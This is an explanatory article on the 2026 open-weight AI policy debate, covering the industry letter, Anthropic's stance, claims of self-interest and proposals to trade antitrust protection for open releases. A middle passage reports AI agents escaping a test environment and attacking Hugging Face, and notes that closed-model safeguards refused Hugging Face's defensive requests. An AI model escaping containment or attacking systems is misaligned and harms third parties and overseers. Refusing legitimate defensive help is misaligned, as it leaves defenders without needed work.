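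The letter concedes that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It also warns that relying on a few closed models leaves the country with a few points of failure. It calls for targeted action against unlawful copying through distillation instead of broad limits on the technique.

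More than 270 companies had signed within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, which also develops AI models. Many of the signatories would profit from open models.

| Signatory | When it signed | What it sells | What it gains from open models |
|---|---|---|---|
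| Nvidia | At launch | Chips | More customers who run their own models |
| Microsoft | At launch | Cloud computing and software | More demand for its computers |
| Replit | At launch | Coding tools built on AI models | Cheaper models to build on |
| Andreessen Horowitz | At launch | Stakes in start-ups, as an investor | Lower costs for those start-ups |
| Palantir | At launch | Software for companies and governments | Custom models it can build and sell |
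| Amazon | Later | Cloud computing | More demand for its computers |
| OpenAI | Later | Access to closed models | Little, and it may lose customers |

OpenAI is the most surprising signatory, but it gave up little by signing. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model, and OpenAI and Google still keep their best ones closed. Signing also spared both companies the criticism Anthropic received for not signing. OpenAI had already told Axios that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness", though it wanted a national framework for managing the risks.

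### Why didn't Anthropic sign?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on the company's website on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be badly misaligned. He thinks open models may increase these risks, but that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones wouldn't help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.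 He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from foreign rivals, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

He wants three other things: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

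Amodei agreed with the letter that open models increase competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access favours defenders, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". In biology, for example, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and noted that new training methods might make open models safer.

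### Does self-interest explain the safety argument?

Anthropic's critics think commercial interest mostly explains its stance on open models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, said that open weights compete with Anthropic's corporate strategy. The Next Web quotes both, along with Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has an interest of his own.

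AI Central points out that Amodei's proposals match his company's interests. Restricting chips and distillation protects the money Anthropic has invested in its models. Testing would apply to everyone, but if a model failed whenever someone could fine-tune away its safeguards, every capable open model would fail, and the test would amount to a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, complains more broadly that Anthropic opposes a ban but would prohibit everything that makes open models good.

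Other critics think the fears are sincere but worry about who will write the rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke of King's College London calls the timing of the laboratories' appeals to slow down "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks the laboratories have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doesn't want the companies to form "a safety cartel". The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but thinks restrictions may favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

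The charge about timing is weaker against Anthropic than against the industry. Amodei described the same two fears in an essay six months earlier, and Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 against opening the most capable models, long before Kimi K3 threatened any company's sales.

Chip and cloud companies deserve the same suspicion. Nvidia profits from open models and would lose sales under the chip controls that Amodei wants. On the day Palantir announced an expanded partnership with Nvidia to build custom open models, its chief executive attacked the prices of closed ones on television. Some companies have interests on both sides. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) notes. Both also rent computers to people who run open models.

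None of this shows that either side is wrong. A lock maker has a commercial reason to warn about burglary, but that doesn't change the number of burglaries. A company's motive is a good reason to check its claims, and to discount any that nobody outside the company can check. But the motive doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 helps attackers more than defenders.

The letter's claim that closed models can fail, for instance, would be true even if Nvidia had written it only to sell chips. That same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Nearly all the agents were running an unpublished internal OpenAI model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself only because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked its requests for help.

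A company's safety motives are easier to distinguish from its profit motives when the two would lead to different actions. Anthropic opposed banning Chinese models, although a ban would have helped its sales, and it proposed tests that would apply to its own models. Both suggest that it isn't acting only for profit. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped. The pause was costly, but OpenAI was also under pressure to respond.

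Safety may explain why Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos closed, but it doesn't easily explain why the company's oldest models are closed too. Its models from 2023 are far weaker than those anyone can now download, so publishing them would add almost no risk of misuse, and by Amodei's own reasoning they would be a public good. Yet Masnick notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Commercial caution is a better explanation, perhaps including a fear of revealing how the company trains its models.

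Nvidia praises open AI models, which help it sell chips, but it keeps much of CUDA proprietary. CUDA is the software that ties many developers to Nvidia's chips.

The views of people who sell neither models nor chips are also useful. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". DeepSeek, which built its reputation on open weights, now reserves the right to withhold its most dangerous models. It has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the risks of openness, although the policy would also make it easier to keep a valuable model for itself.

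Independent tests would be the best evidence. Testers could give one group an open model, another a closed model with its normal safeguards, and a third only ordinary tools, then measure how much each group achieved in a simulated attack or defence. They would need to publish their method before seeing the results. A company would look self-interested if it still demanded restrictions after open models had repeatedly proved harmless, or opposed restrictions after the models had proved dangerous. The protections proposed in the letter would be tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting until a model has hurt someone, the standard works badly for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

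### Should laboratories publish models in return for antitrust protection?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially those to produce less or slow innovation. Laboratories say this makes it risky to cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, describes the same fear inside the laboratories. The issue became more pressing on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow frontier model development until safety research caught up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreed slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protections cover it only partly.

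The government has also given companies little guidance. It withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that officials asked for comments on new ones but hadn't issued any after the comment period closed in May. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the laboratories' request for an exemption "a ruse". Cooperation does carry a real risk, because companies that jointly decide which models are safe enough to release can also delay a competitor's model.

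In October three scholars at the Manhattan Institute, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposed protecting laboratories from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate on safety or on preventing the theft or distillation of their models. In return, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk tests. The laboratories could keep their newest models closed and publish older or weaker ones.

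The scholars worry most that businesses are building on Chinese models because American companies release open ones only occasionally. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. In a 2025 US government evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models. If American companies released open models regularly, hosting companies could compete on price to offer them, and customers could plan around the next release.

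In the earlier example, publishing after nine months cost the developer $76 million, so it would accept the trade only if the antitrust protection were worth more than that. Otherwise it would refuse, and the public would get neither the cooperation nor the open model. That would be a serious loss if the cooperation was a good idea.

The schedule would also be hard to set. The best open models are perhaps six months behind the best closed ones. A laboratory that waited a year to publish its models would usually release something worse than people could already download, so few businesses would switch. Publishing after three months would put American models ahead, but it would lose the laboratories far more sales and give defenders less time to fix their systems than they have now. Gupta, Fuller and Speer accept that the models must be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and harmless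 to the laboratories' intellectual property, and that few models will meet all three conditions.

Another problem is deciding whether a laboratory should keep its antitrust protection when its model fails the risk test. Keeping it would give the laboratory a reason to want its models to fail, while losing it would give the laboratory a reason to hide dangerous abilities from the testers, who would also be under pressure to approve the model. One solution would be to make the laboratory publish a safer substitute, such as a smaller version or one trained without the dangerous material. The testers would need to be independent of both the laboratories and the officials promoting American exports. The White House's current testing programme couldn't be used for this because it exempts open weights.

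The trade also doesn't address liability. Someone harmed by a model published on schedule could still sue for negligence, and the developer would have to argue that passing the test showed reasonable care. If the laboratories used their protection to hold back competitors at the frontier, publishing last year's models wouldn't undo the damage.

*Position* (2025) makes a more modest proposal, which would require laboratories to release "analog" versions of their frontier models, a small fraction of the original size, after a delay. The paper cites evidence that what researchers learn from small models often applies to large ones. Releasing analogs would cost laboratories much less in lost sales and would probably be safer. It would help scientists more than businesses, which would still have good reason to choose a larger Chinese model.
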